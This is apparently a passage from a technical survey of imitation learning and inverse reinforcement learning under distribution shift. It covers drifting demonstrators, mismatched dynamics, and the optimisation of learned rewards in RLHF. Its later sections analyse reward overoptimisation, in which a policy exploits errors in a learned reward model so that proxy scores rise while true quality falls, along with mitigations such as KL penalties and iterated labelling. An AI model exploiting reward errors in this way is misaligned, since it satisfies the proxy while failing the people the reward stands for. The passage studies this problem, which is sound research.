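$$\epsilon_\Pi=\max_{\pi,r}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi_E}\big[\max_a A_r^{\pi}(s,a)\big]-\max_{\pi'\in\Pi}\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi_E,\,a\sim\pi'}\big[A_r^{\pi}(s,a)\big]\Big\}.$$

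It compares the best possible one-step improvement in the expert's states with the best improvement the policy class allows. Suppose a car hidden from the cameras determines which of two lanes is better in 1% of those states. The learner picks a lane at random, and the right choice would gain 1 while the wrong one would lose 1. An unrestricted policy could improve by 0.01 on average, but no policy in the learner's class could improve at all, so the difference for this policy and reward is 0.01.

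With unlimited expert data, Espinosa-Dice and colleagues prove that after $n$ rounds the regret is at most of order

$$H\epsilon_\Pi+H^2\epsilon+H\sqrt{\frac{\ln|\mathcal R|}{n}},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the error of the policy step and $|\mathcal R|$ the number of candidate rewards. If $\epsilon_\Pi$ is 0.01 and $H$ is 100, the limits of the policy class cost at most 1. But $\epsilon_\Pi$ can be as large as $H$, which brings back the quadratic growth of cloning. It is also a maximum over all policies and rewards, so nobody can read it off a set of demonstrations.

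GUITAR, the algorithm of Espinosa-Dice and colleagues, can start the learner from a mix of expert states and states from other stored data, such as clumsy driving. This helps when there are too few demonstrations to represent everywhere the expert goes. It may also help when the expert's states are the wrong places for a less capable learner to practise. Poor drivers' logs are therefore useful even though their actions are not worth copying.

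### Optimism when rollouts can correct the model

A learner that can interact with the environment may do better to be optimistic about unknown transitions than to assume the worst, as offline methods do, because the next rollout will expose the error. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Li, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) analyses such an algorithm. It updates the reward by a no-regret rule. It then keeps every dynamics model that fits the transitions seen so far almost as well as the best one, and picks the combination of policy and model with the highest predicted return. If the prediction is wrong, the resulting trajectory usually rules that model out.

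Their bounds are *second-order*, meaning that they shrink with the variance of the return. With the total reward of an episode scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the leading terms for a regret of $\epsilon$ are

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}_E\,\log|\mathcal R|}{\epsilon^2}\ \text{demonstrations}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{\mathrm{Var}\;d\,\log|\mathcal P|}{\epsilon^2}\ \text{episodes of interaction},$$

apart from logarithmic factors. $\mathrm{Var}_E$ is the variance of the expert's return, $\mathrm{Var}$ is the corresponding variance for the policies involved, $|\mathcal P|$ is the number of candidate models, and $d$ measures how many surprises the class of models can still produce after fitting past data. An expert who succeeds 99% of the time has a variance of 0.0099, about a twenty-fifth of the variance for an expert who succeeds half the time, so the leading term asks for about a twenty-fifth as many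 demonstrations.

According to the comparison by Li, Zhou and Zhang, the same bound on demonstrations holds for cloning a stochastic expert, but with the number of candidate *policies* in place of the number of candidate rewards. Interaction therefore helps most when the expert's aims are simpler than the expert's behaviour. With a thousand candidate rewards and $10^{300}$ candidate policies, the logarithms of these numbers differ by a factor of 100. Any method needs at least on the order of $\mathrm{Var}_E/\epsilon^2$ demonstrations, so more interaction can't fully replace them.

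The theorem assumes that the classes contain the true reward, the true dynamics and the optimal policy, and that the dynamics are the same at every step. It also assumes that the algorithm can search over all policies and plausible models at once. This is infeasible with neural networks, so the practical version approximates the search.

The algorithm starts with no transitions, but transitions from an old archive could narrow down the models before the first rollout if the environment has not changed. Optimism makes the learner deliberately try actions whose outcomes it doesn't know, which is acceptable in a simulator but may be unacceptable on a road.

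### Choosing among the responses

When no interaction is possible, the choice of method depends on the larger data set. The classifier that estimates density ratios can be used to compare the demonstrations with the other transitions. If it can identify a group of expert pairs with near certainty, the other data contain almost nothing like them, so a model trained on both sets will have to rely mostly on the demonstrations in those states. If the two sets overlap well, a pessimistic model is worth trying, and the evidence favors the maximum-likelihood method when demonstrations are a small part of the archive. If there is no second data set, a learned model offers little beyond cloning.

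When rollouts are practical to collect and mistakes are harmless, hybrid training is more robust because it doesn't depend on guesses about transitions that nobody recorded. If a simulator can start from any state, resets are worth adding, especially for long tasks where reward is rare. But a simulator is also a model, and a policy can exploit its errors just as it can exploit those of a learned model. If the learner has weaker sensors or fewer possible actions than the expert, it should practise from a wider range of states and rely less on staying near the demonstrations.

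These responses can also be used in sequence. A pessimistic policy trained on old data is a reasonable first policy for a closed test track, because it avoids states and actions that the data doesn't cover. Its rollouts then add transitions near the old data, so the next model can be less pessimistic there.

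## When the expert, the task or the environment has changed since the data were collected

In a conditional shift, the expert would now choose differently in a recorded state. Reweighting the states can't correct this. If $\mu(s)$ is the share of the stored data in state $s$ and $\pi_E^{\text{old}}$ is the expert's old policy, giving each state a weight $w(s)$ produces the action frequencies

$$\frac{w(s)\,\mu(s)\,\pi_E^{\text{old}}(a\mid s)}{\sum_{a'}w(s)\,\mu(s)\,\pi_E^{\text{old}}(a'\mid s)}=\pi_E^{\text{old}}(a\mid s).$$

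Weights that depend only on the state can't correct for a change in the expert's policy, because they cancel when estimating the probability of each action in a given state. Weights that also depend on the action could make the old choices match the new policy, but the correct weight is the new probability of the action divided by the old one, so computing it requires already knowing that policy.

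More old data makes the problem worse. Suppose the archive has 1,000 old steps on the shoulder in which drivers steered back, and 100 recent steps in which they stayed because the shoulder is now open to traffic. A model fitted to all of them predicts that drivers steer back 91% of the time. Under the entropy model with $\lambda=1$, these 10-to-1 odds imply that steering back is worth 2.3 more than staying, although today's drivers prefer to stay.

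The use of old demonstrations depends on what has changed. An expert's behaviour depends on the reward, the dynamics and what the expert knows about both. If only the dynamics or the expert's knowledge has changed, old demonstrations are still evidence about the current reward, provided the algorithm interprets them using the dynamics and the expert's knowledge from when they were collected. If the reward has changed, they are evidence about the expert's previous reward.

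### Demonstrators who were still learning

People often record demonstrations while they are getting used to a new robot or task. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, model such a demonstrator with two rules. One turns the demonstrator's current estimates of the value of each action into a policy, and the other updates those estimates after each trajectory. For every candidate reward, their algorithm goes through the trajectories in order:

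1. Compute the policy that a learner with this reward would have by now.
2. Multiply the candidate's probability by the probability of the recorded actions under that policy.
3. Work out the rewards that the learner would have received on this trajectory, and update the simulated learner.

Their smallest example shows why a learner's choices can reveal preferences that an expert's choices don't. One action usually yields an apple and another usually yields a banana, but with probability $\epsilon$ the outcomes are swapped. At $\epsilon=0.5$ the action makes no difference, so a demonstrator who knows this chooses at random and reveals no preference. A learner who doesn't know it tends to repeat whatever action preceded the fruit they like. Suppose the liked fruit is worth 1 and the other $-1$, and the learner takes a single trial at face value. With moderately noisy choices (odds of $e$ to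 1 for an advantage of 1), the learner repeats the action 73% of the time after the liked fruit and 27% of the time after the other.

Giles and Chan then built an environment with four states and four candidate rewards that differ only by shaping terms, so a fixed expert behaves identically under all four. Observing such an expert did not change the probability of the true reward, but observing a learner for 500 trajectories raised it almost to 1 when the learner's choices were fairly consistent.

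This seems to resolve the ambiguity of demonstrations from a single environment, but it also assumes that the learner's initial estimates were all zero. Suppose transitions are deterministic and the learner updates by Q-learning, which moves each estimate towards the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. If the shaping adds $v(s)-\gamma v(s')$ to the reward, a learner whose initial estimates are higher by $v(s)$ will behave exactly as the original learner does under the original reward. The data therefore separate these rewards only if we know the learner's initial estimates. We know them for a simulated learner, but not for a person starting on a new robot, whose initial expectations nobody recorded.

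In a 5-by-5 grid with 25 candidate rewards, learners were more informative than fixed experts when choices were noisy but less informative when choices were consistent. In small random environments, each trajectory from a learner carried less information than one from an expert, but the whole sequence carried more. Giles and Chan explain that a fixed expert keeps answering the same question, while a learner reacts to many different experiences.

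Using the wrong model removed almost all of the benefit. In the grid, when the algorithm treated a learner as a fixed expert, the probability of the true reward barely rose from its prior of 4% after 181 trajectories. Treating a fixed expert as a learner was about as bad. Getting details of the learning rule wrong mattered less. For one type of learner, the probability of the true reward still reached at least 20% over most of the range of a parameter that the algorithm had wrong.

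Early trajectories harmed inference most when the algorithm ignored the demonstrators' learning, which supports the common practice of letting people practise before recording them. If an archive shows when each demonstrator started, dropping the early sessions is an easy precaution. Modelling the learning could extract more information from the data, but all of this evidence comes from simulated demonstrators, and none of the experiments tested whether people learn by such rules.

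### Inferring a reward from policy updates

When the demonstrator is a machine that learns by gradient steps, its updates carry information of their own. Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents*, study an agent that updates its policy parameters $\theta$ by

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t+\alpha\,\gamma^t\,r(s_{t+1})\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t).$$

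An observer who knew the parameters before and after the step, and the learning rate $\alpha$, could solve for the reward. Since the parameters are hidden, Sivakumar and colleagues group $B$ consecutive trajectories into a bundle, clone one policy from each bundle, and fit a reward network that explains the change in parameters from one clone to the next.

A larger bundle gives the clone more data but mixes policies from different times. Let successive policies differ by at most $\epsilon$ in total variation in every state, let each trajectory have $T$ steps, and let $|\Pi|$ be the number of candidate policies. Sivakumar and colleagues bound the clone's mean squared error, as an estimate of the first policy in the bundle, by

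$$\frac{4\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\epsilon\,(B-1)\;+\;2\,\big[\epsilon\,(B-1)\big]^2\;+\;\frac{4}{BT}\,\ln\frac{|\Pi|}{\delta}.$$

The last term falls as the bundle size $B$ grows and the others rise, so there is a best value of $B$. Similarly, there is a best size for the window over a learner's past policies in adversarial imitation.

The test used a 7-by-7 grid, with 5,000 trajectories of 15 steps and bundles of 15 trajectories. A new policy trained on the recovered reward did as well as the original agent, with an average score of 57.8 against 57.5. The first 750 trajectories were enough to recover the rough shape of the reward. The estimates varied most in states the agent seldom visited. The score fell to 46.9 when the cloned network was twice as wide as the agent's, so the method is somewhat sensitive to network width, which an outside observer has to guess.

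The theorem does not explain this success. With their discount factor of 0.999, the first term alone exceeds 1, the largest possible error, unless $\epsilon$ is below about 0.000018. At that rate, the policy could change by at most 0.09 in any state over all 5,000 trajectories, which is too little to learn the task. In practice, one has to choose a bundle size by trying several.

### Demonstrations recorded under different dynamics

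Suppose an expert drove in winter and, despite steering for the lane, slid onto the shoulder in 20% of steps. A learner that imitates those proportions on a dry road will deliberately drive on the shoulder in 20% of steps, although it could easily have kept this to 2%.

Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, bound the loss from this kind of mistake. Their learner matches the expert's discounted share of time in each state, and the reward depends only on the state. Let $P_E$ and $P_L$ be the transition probabilities in the expert's and the learner's environments, and let $R_{\max}$ be the largest absolute reward. Compared with a learner whose expert demonstrates in the learner's own environment, the loss in discounted return is at most

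$$\frac{\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\;\max_{s,a}\sum_{s'}\big|P_L(s'\mid s,a)-P_E(s'\mid s,a)\big|.$$

A learner that matches the expert's state proportions exactly also earns the expert's return, because the reward depends only on the state. The loss is therefore the difference between the best returns available in the two environments. The bound limits this difference, and Viano and colleagues show that it is tight. However, it is useful only when the two environments are very similar. With rewards between $-1$ and $1$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the returns of any two policies differ by at most 200, and the bound reaches 200 once the transition probabilities differ by a total variation of about 0.01 at a single state-action pair. Someone who plans to match an expert inside a simulator can use the same formula to calculate how accurate the simulator must be.

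If the learner's environment is harder than the expert's, there may be no policy that visits each state as often as the expert did. Suppose the expert never left the lane on a dry road, while on ice the car stays in the lane with probability 0.99 when it steers for the lane and 0.5 when it steers for the shoulder. No policy on ice avoids the shoulder completely. Viano and colleagues test whether a matching policy exists by checking whether a system of linear equations has a solution. In this example the equations have a solution, but it requires steering for the lane with probability 1.02 and for the shoulder with probability −0.02. The test should therefore also check that at least one solution has no negative probabilities.

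Inferring a reward instead of matching proportions helps only if the expert's dynamics are known. A driver who spends 20% of the time on the shoulder of an icy road may dislike the shoulder, while the same figure on a dry road suggests the driver is fairly happy there. Viano and colleagues point out that an algorithm can choose an environment and find a reward that reproduces the expert's proportions in it, but there is no way to tell whether this is the expert's reward. They therefore look for a policy that is robust to a range of dynamics. The learner prepares for the worst case against an imaginary opponent that can replace a fixed share of the learner's transition probabilities with any others. They report steadier performance than the standard method when the learner's dynamics differ from the expert's, in both small and continuous problems, although their approach doesn't recover the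 expert's reward.

### Rewards that survive new dynamics

Even when the expert's dynamics are known exactly, several rewards fit the demonstrations, and they may disagree in a new environment. By the formula of Cao and colleagues, two rewards that fit the same noisy expert differ by $v(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[v(s')]$ for some function $v$. Under the new dynamics this equals

$$\Big(v(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[v(s')]\Big)+\gamma\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[v(s')]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[v(s')]\Big).$$

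The first bracket cancels along a trajectory, so it does no harm. The remainder is at most $\gamma$ times the range of $v$ times the total variation distance between the old and new transitions.

For the driver whose behaviour fits both the steering reward and the lane reward, $v$ is 4.44 in the lane and 0 on the shoulder. If steering for the lane always succeeded before and now succeeds 90% of the time, the two rewards differ by at most $0.9\times4.44\times0.1=0.4$ per step, or 4 in discounted total. In the old environment, the gap between always steering for the lane and always steering for the shoulder was 40, which is much larger. If a new vehicle's steering were reversed, the total difference between the rewards could also reach 40. An agent with the steering reward would then steer for the lane and end up on the shoulder, while one with the lane reward would learn to steer the other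 way.

Viano and colleagues restrict the reward to states because the action that reaches a goal depends on the dynamics, so a reward for the action itself may be wrong once the dynamics change. AIRL, which Fu, Luo and Levine designed to learn robust rewards, transferred poorly when Hoshino and colleagues tested it with limited interaction. A state-only reward also leaves out anything the expert cares about in the action, such as the discomfort of hard braking, unless the state records it.

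Zhao and colleagues deal with the other source of error, which is estimating a reward from limited data. Their transfer theorem extends concentrability to two environments. The coefficient is the largest ratio between how often the evaluation policy visits a state-action pair in the new environment and how often the behaviour policy visited it in the old one:

$$C_{\text{transfer}}=\max_{h,s,a}\frac{d_h^{\text{new},\pi}(s,a)}{d_h^{\text{old},\text{data}}(s,a)}.$$

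The number of episodes needed for accuracy $\epsilon$ is of order $H^4SA\,C_{\text{transfer}}\log\mathcal N/\epsilon^2$, plus a smaller term when the expert names only a single action. If a good policy on ice must spend at least 20% of its steps on the shoulder, but only 2% of the steps in the dry-road data are there, then $C_{\text{transfer}}$ is at least 10, and the bound requires at least ten times as many episodes as it would if $C_{\text{transfer}}$ were 1.

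Planning with the pessimistic reward in the new environment then has the same form of regret bound as in the old one. But the regret is measured under the reward that the chosen $V$ and $A$ would give with perfect knowledge of the *old* environment. The theorem would hold for the steering reward in the wrongly connected vehicle, and the resulting policy would be almost optimal for a reward that sends the vehicle onto the shoulder. When the new environment has its own expert, Zhao and colleagues also assume that every reward that fits the old expert fits the new one. They consider this approximately true when the two problems are close.

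They also prove a version for a learner that can still explore the old environment and query the expert there, so coverage depends on the best exploration policy and not on the archived data. This version applies only when $\epsilon\le H^{-9}(SA)^{-6}$. With ten steps, two states and two actions, that requires an error of at most about $2\times10^{-13}$, which is far more accuracy than anyone needs.

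### Old transitions with new interaction

The policy step also uses transitions from the old data, and a change in the environment biases those too. *Offline-Online Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture MDPs* (Zhang and Sinclair, 2026) gives conditions under which such data still help a learner that can interact with the new environment. Its rewards are known in advance rather than inferred from demonstrations, so IRL could use the result at most for planning under a fixed reward.

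The model assumes that transition probabilities are weighted sums of known features. The unknown weights in the old and new environments differ by at most $\Delta$, which the learner must know. A coverage number $\tau$ measures how much information the average stored trajectory provides about the least well-covered direction of the features. The algorithm keeps two estimates of the new dynamics, one from new data alone and one from old and new data together. It plans optimistically using only models that are plausible under both estimates. Even if the old data are misleading, the estimate from new data keeps the regret bound at the same order as without any old data.

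Over $K$ new episodes, the total regret of a learner that uses only new data grows like $\sqrt K$. When coverage is good, adding $M$ old trajectories reduces this to $K^{1/2-\epsilon}$ if $M$ is at least of order $K^{1+2\epsilon}$ and the shift $\Delta$ is at most of order $K^{-1/2-\epsilon}$. For 10,000 new episodes and $\epsilon=1/4$, ignoring constants, reducing the growth factor from 100 to 10 requires at least a million old trajectories and a shift of at most 0.001. The tolerated shift shrinks as $K$ grows, because a learner with plenty of new data gains little from slightly biased old data.

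The tolerated shift shrinks in proportion as coverage weakens. Zhang and Sinclair also show that the usual partial-coverage conditions are not sufficient, because data that cover the best policy in the old environment may contain little about the best policy in the new one. They prove a nearly matching lower bound for good coverage, so a better algorithm could not relax the conditions much. The practical difficulty is that someone has to supply $\Delta$ from knowledge of how the environment changed.

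### Preferences that drift

If the expert's preferences have changed by an unknown amount, even last month's demonstrations provide no guarantee about the current reward. We can calculate how old the demonstrations we use can be if we know a limit on how fast preferences drift.

The following calculation is illustrative and its numbers are invented. An archive grows by 100 demonstrations a month, and we use the most recent $W$ months to estimate a quantity that the reward step depends on, such as the expert's share of time on the shoulder. Let the sampling error be $1/\sqrt{100W}$. Let the true value drift by at most 0.01 a month. The average demonstration is $W/2$ months old, so drift adds up to $0.005W$, and the total error is

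$$e(W)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{100W}}+0.005\,W.$$

| Window | Sampling error | Error from drift | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.100 | 0.005 | 0.105 |
| 4.6 months | 0.046 | 0.023 | 0.070 |
| 12 months | 0.029 | 0.060 | 0.089 |
| 24 months | 0.020 | 0.120 | 0.140 |

The best window is about 4.6 months. Using the whole two-year archive provides five times as much data but doubles the error. If the reward differs by at most 1 between lane and shoulder, a learner that exactly matches the estimate from the best window collects at most 7 less reward than today's expert over 100 steps. With the full archive, the shortfall is at most 14.

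With $n$ demonstrations a month and a drift of $\rho$ a month, the best window is $(\rho^2n)^{-1/3}$ months and its error is $1.5\,(\rho/n)^{1/3}$. Collecting eight times as many demonstrations each month would halve the error, while keeping a longer archive would not reduce it. If the drift were twice as fast, the best window would shrink to 2.9 months and the error would rise to 0.088. The calculation assumes steady drift in one direction. Older data do less harm if preferences move back and forth.

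When the change is abrupt, the right window instead begins at the change. If the road authority opened the shoulder two months ago, most of the data in a 4.6-month window comes from drivers who were following the old rules.

The IRL theorems of Sivakumar, Viano and Zhao and their colleagues all assume that the demonstrator's reward stays fixed, so none covers bounded drift in preferences. The bound for bundles comes closest, because its proof requires only that successive policies be similar, whether they differ because of learning or changing tastes. It would therefore also limit the error of a policy cloned from an expert whose preferences drift slowly. Inferring the expert's present reward from that policy requires a further argument.

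### Detecting a change

A direct check is to fit one model of the expert's choices to the old demonstrations, another to part of the recent ones and a third to both sets together, and compare how well each predicts the held-out recent demonstrations. The comparison should use the probability of each action given the state, because a model of whole trajectories could also predict poorly if the expert now visits different states, which is only a covariate shift.

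Suppose drivers steer back from the shoulder 90% of the time in the old data and 70% of the time in the recent training data. In 20 further recent steps on the shoulder, drivers steer back 14 times. The log-likelihood is $-15.3$ under the old model and $-12.2$ under the recent one, so the recent model makes these choices about 22 times as probable. This is fairly strong evidence of a change if the steps are independent. Because steps from the same drive are not independent, it is safer to hold out whole drives and compare the two models' average scores on them.

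Smaller changes take much more data to detect. If the share had fallen from 90% to 80%, evidence of similar strength would take about 70 steps on the shoulder. If drivers spend 2% of their time there, collecting those 70 steps requires about 3,500 recorded steps in total. A test that averages over all states could easily miss the change.

One can use the same comparison to choose the window when the drift rate is unknown. One fits models to the last month, the last three months, the last year and so on, and keeps the window whose model best predicts recent held-out drives. If the pooled model predicts these drives best, the old data still help on average, even if the expert has changed slightly.

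Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, survey a related problem in which a model with fixed parameters must identify which of its stored experience still applies. They list change-point detection, sliding windows, gradual discounting of old samples and restarts as existing tools for bandits and reinforcement learning. They also note that old evidence can become useful again when earlier conditions return. In a driving archive, for example, last winter's demonstrations may be more relevant to this winter than last summer's, so a window based only on age can discard the more useful data.

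If the expert's choices change, the choices alone do not show why. Comparing old and recent transitions helps, because how often each next state follows a given state-action pair does not depend on what the expert wants.

| What the comparison finds | Likely cause | Use of the old demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Choices and transitions both match | No change large enough to detect | Pool them with the recent ones |
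| Transitions differ, and one reward explains both sets of choices | New dynamics | Fit one reward, using each period's own transition model |
| Transitions match, and choices improve over the first sessions and then settle | A demonstrator who was learning | Model the learning, or drop the early sessions |
| Transitions match, and experienced demonstrators choose differently | New preferences or a new task | Use a short window, or only data from after the change |

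If the dynamics have changed, a very flexible reward function may fit the data from both periods even if the expert's preferences changed too. If the expert is still available, asking what they would do now in a few dozen recorded states is quicker than any of these tests. Asking why they would act differently may also identify the cause.

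## Optimising and testing a reward fitted to older data

Optimising a learned reward shifts the state distribution again, even if the expert, task and environment have not changed. The optimiser searches for behaviour with a high estimated reward, and the estimate is often highest where it exceeds the true reward. The resulting policy may therefore spend most of its time in states that the old data cover least.

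### How optimisation finds the errors in a reward

Suppose a planner picks the route with the highest estimated reward from 100 routes that are all truly worth 1, and each estimate has an independent random error with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest estimate will be about 1.25. Suppose there are also ten routes that few people have driven, which are worth only 0.5 and whose errors have a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate among these ten will be about 2, and the planner will pick one of them about 92% of the time.

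A learned reward can fit the training data well and still lead to a bad policy, as Fluri, Lang and colleagues argue in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions: Low Training Error Does Not Guarantee Low Regret* (2024). Suppose the true reward lies between 0 and 1, and a bad policy can stay within a region that contains a share $m$ of the stored data. Suppose also that the learned reward is exactly right outside this region and slightly above 1 everywhere inside it. Its average error over the data is at most about $m$, yet the bad policy is optimal under it. A guarantee that the average error is below $\epsilon$ therefore does not protect against a bad policy that can stay where less than $\epsilon$ of the data lie.

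In the driving example, 2% of the stored steps are on the shoulder. Suppose the true reward is 1 in the lane and 0 on the shoulder, and the learned reward is 1 in the lane and 1.1 on the shoulder. The learned reward's average error on the stored data is 0.022. Over 100 steps, the policy that generated the data has a return of 100.2 under the learned reward, close to its true return of 98. But the policy that maximises the learned reward always drives on the shoulder, for a true return of 0.

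Low training error does bound the regret if the data cover both the best policy $\pi^\star$ and the policy $\hat\pi$ that the optimiser returns. By the transfer inequality, the learned reward misstates the return of a policy $\pi$ by at most $HC^{\pi}\epsilon$, where $C^\pi$ is its worst-case concentrability coefficient. Since $\hat\pi$ does at least as well as $\pi^\star$ under the learned reward,

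$$J(\pi^\star,r)-J(\hat\pi,r)\le H\,\big(C^{\pi^\star}+C^{\hat\pi}\big)\,\epsilon.$$

The coefficients in the example are 1.02 and 50, so the bound is 112 and the actual regret is 100. The average error would have to be about 0.0002 to bring the bound below 1. Having this guarantee before optimising requires all-policy coverage, because $\hat\pi$ is still unknown.

Even when coverage is perfect, two numerically close rewards can favour different policies. *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda*, an overview of research on when learned rewards are reliable, points out that two rewards can be arbitrarily close and still rank all policies in opposite order. For example, one reward might be 0.501 per step in the lane and 0.500 on the shoulder, and the other the reverse. Optimising the wrong one loses only 0.1 over 100 steps, but this is the entire difference in return between the best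 policy and the worst. Any regret bound is therefore worth comparing with the difference in return between a good policy and a bad one.

### What a limit on the policy secures

A common safeguard is to penalise the new policy by $\beta$ times its KL divergence from the policy that generated the data. The best policy then multiplies the old probability of each choice by $\exp(\hat r/\beta)$ and rescales. Suppose each episode is a single choice between lane and shoulder, with the same flawed reward. The share of shoulder choices rises from 2% to 5% with $\beta=0.1$, and to 99.8% with $\beta=0.01$.

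A tight limit on the KL divergence between the new policy and the old one keeps the new policy from becoming much worse. If the divergence is $K$, Pinsker's inequality bounds the total variation distance by $\sqrt{K/2}$. With true rewards between 0 and 1, the average reward per choice can then fall by at most $\sqrt{K/2}$, which is 0.1 for $K=0.02$, however wrong the learned reward is. The same bound applies to increases, so a tight limit also rules out large improvements. When $K$ is 2 or more, the bound is at least 1, the full range of the reward, and so guarantees nothing.

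A moderate limit on KL divergence also leaves room for rare choices that the learned reward overrates. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) notes that a bounded KL divergence still allows exponentially large density ratios. For example, with a limit of 1, a policy may take an action 10% of the time that the old policy took about twice in a million. A data set of 100,000 choices by the old policy would probably contain no example of this action, so its estimated reward would be a guess.

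### Reward models trained on an earlier policy's responses

Most of the evidence on this shift comes from language models and uses preferences, not demonstrations. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fine-tune a model on example responses, which is a form of behavioural cloning. People then compare pairs of the fine-tuned model's responses, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. The usual assumption is that a person prefers response $y_1$ to $y_0$ with probability

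$$\frac{1}{1+\exp\big(r(y_0)-r(y_1)\big)}.$$

Finally, the developers optimise the language model against the reward model. These studies are relevant because they measure what happens when someone optimises a reward fitted to an earlier policy's output. They are not evidence about inferring rewards from behaviour, because the comparisons record which of two responses a person prefers, even when both are poor, and not what an expert would have written.

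Optimising a learned reward model typically leads to overoptimisation. According to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), the model's score almost always keeps rising, while the true reward rises only at first and then often falls. To measure the true reward cheaply, researchers often replace human judges with a much larger reward model, called the gold model, and train a smaller reward model on its preferences.

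#### Coverage and the form of the penalty

Song and colleagues prove a regret bound for this procedure. Let $\epsilon$ be the reward model's mean squared error on the old policy's responses, and let $C$ bound the density ratio for every policy within a certain KL divergence of the old one. If the learned reward is bounded, the regret in the penalised objective is at most of order $C\sqrt\epsilon$.

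They prove that direct preference optimisation (DPO) has no such guarantee. DPO skips the reward model and fits the policy directly to the stored comparisons. Suppose there are three possible responses and the old policy never produced the third. A policy whose implied rewards for the other two are each too low by $\sqrt\epsilon$ still fits the data well. But it gives each of them only $\exp(-\sqrt\epsilon/\beta)$ times the probability it should, and the remainder goes to the third response. With $\epsilon=0.0001$ and $\beta=0.1$, the third response makes up 9.5% of outputs. RLHF avoids this because it computes the penalty on the new policy's own samples, so producing the third response would make the penalty infinite.

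Adding a KL penalty to DPO requires new samples but no new labels. Song and colleagues tested this on a summarisation task with three random seeds. For the larger of two models, the penalty raised the win rate against human-written summaries from 44.4% to 50.5% and lowered the KL divergence from 69 to 49. Both divergences are far above the range in which Pinsker's inequality is informative, so the penalty reduces the risk but doesn't give a useful bound on the loss.

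#### Off-policy correction of the reward model

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, try to correct the reward model itself. If the class of reward models contained the true reward, unlimited comparisons of the old responses would identify it wherever the old policy might go. When the class is too simple, the model that fits best on old responses generally isn't the one that fits best on new ones, and more old data do not close the gap. They therefore weight each stored comparison by

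$$w=\frac{\pi(y^+)\,\pi(y^-)}{\pi^{\text{old}}(y^+)\,\pi^{\text{old}}(y^-)},$$

where $y^+$ and $y^-$ are the preferred and rejected responses and all probabilities depend on the prompt. The human's preference cancels because it is the same function under both policies. With these weights the reward model converges to the best one for the current policy, at a rate that worsens in proportion to the largest weight.

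A language model gives every response some probability, so the ratio is always defined, but it can be very large. If each token is 1.2 times as likely under the new policy as under the old one, the weight for a comparison of two 50-token responses is about 83 million. Ackermann and colleagues raise the weights to the power 0.001, which turns 83 million into 1.018, and apply a further adjustment that brings large weights closer to 1. As a result, the comparisons in their language-model experiments had almost equal weights.

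The method still improved results. On the summarisation task with a model of one billion parameters and three seeds, the gold model preferred its summaries to the reference summaries 73.6% of the time, compared with 62.9% for standard RLHF. It also moves the anchor of the KL penalty to the latest policy at each stage. An ablation with a single seed separates some of the changes:

| Training | Win rate |
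|---|---|
| Standard RLHF | 59.6% |
| With a reset of the value function | 60.0% |
| With a moving anchor and the original reward model | 67.5% |
| Full method, two stages | 68.6% |
| Full method, three stages | 71.7% |

Moving the anchor accounts for much of the gain. Loosening the penalty in standard RLHF also helped but didn't match the full method. Varying the exponent from 0.001 to 0.03 made no consistent difference, and the ablation has no run that retrains the reward model with equal weights. The results therefore support training in stages more clearly than importance weighting. Training in stages may help because a retrained reward model makes somewhat different mistakes, so the policy can no longer exploit the old ones.

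#### Collecting new preferences in rounds

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied what happens when new labels are available. In each of four rounds, a gold model with seven billion parameters compared the latest policy's responses to each of 1,000 prompts. They then trained a new reward model with 70 million parameters on the labels and optimised the policy against it. They used eight seeds in most settings.

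In the first round, the gold score collapsed and became negative once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high divergences. Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked better than using only the latest round. When the pooled data was sampled down to the size of one round, it did only slightly better than the latest round alone, so much of the benefit seems to come from having more data. Pooling was sound here because the gold model's preferences never changed, but with people whose preferences drift, it would include outdated labels.

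Restarting each round from the original fine-tuned model was the most robust choice. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from earlier overoptimisation. Most methods improved little after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained in every method.

Combining the reward models from successive rounds did not beat using the latest one at this size. With reward models of 160 million parameters, averaging their scores or taking the lowest score worked almost as well as pooling the data. All the models in these experiments are small, and a fixed gold model is more consistent than human judges, so the number of useful rounds may differ with larger models or human judges.

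### Rewards from demonstrations for language models

A language model's reward can also be learned from demonstrations. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), a review, treats supervised fine-tuning as behavioural cloning and presents IRL as a way to learn the reward and the policy together. It motivates IRL partly by the quadratic growth of cloning errors, but that growth is only the worst case. The more distinctive benefit is that the learned reward can score responses nobody demonstrated. Because the next state is the text so far plus the chosen token, the dynamics are known exactly, and errors in the reward are the main concern.

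*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal, 2026) directly tests the effect of freezing such a reward. Its method, PARED, describes each response by eight features: scores for helpfulness and harmlessness from another language model, the proportions of several topics, and length. A logistic classifier learns to distinguish demonstrations from the policy's responses, using the features, their squares and their products. The reward is the classifier's log-probability that a response is a demonstration. The standard version keeps refitting the classifier to recent responses, while the frozen version fits it once.

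The experiment used 4,000 demonstrations for adult and child audiences and a policy with three billion parameters. Another language model compared the resulting responses with the original model's. Excluding ties, fine-tuning alone won 79.0% of the comparisons.

| Starting policy | Reward | All eight features | Without length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | Frozen | 67.0% | 83.2% |
| Original model | Refitted | 72.1% | 84.6% |
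| Fine-tuned model | Frozen | 58.1% | 83.7% |
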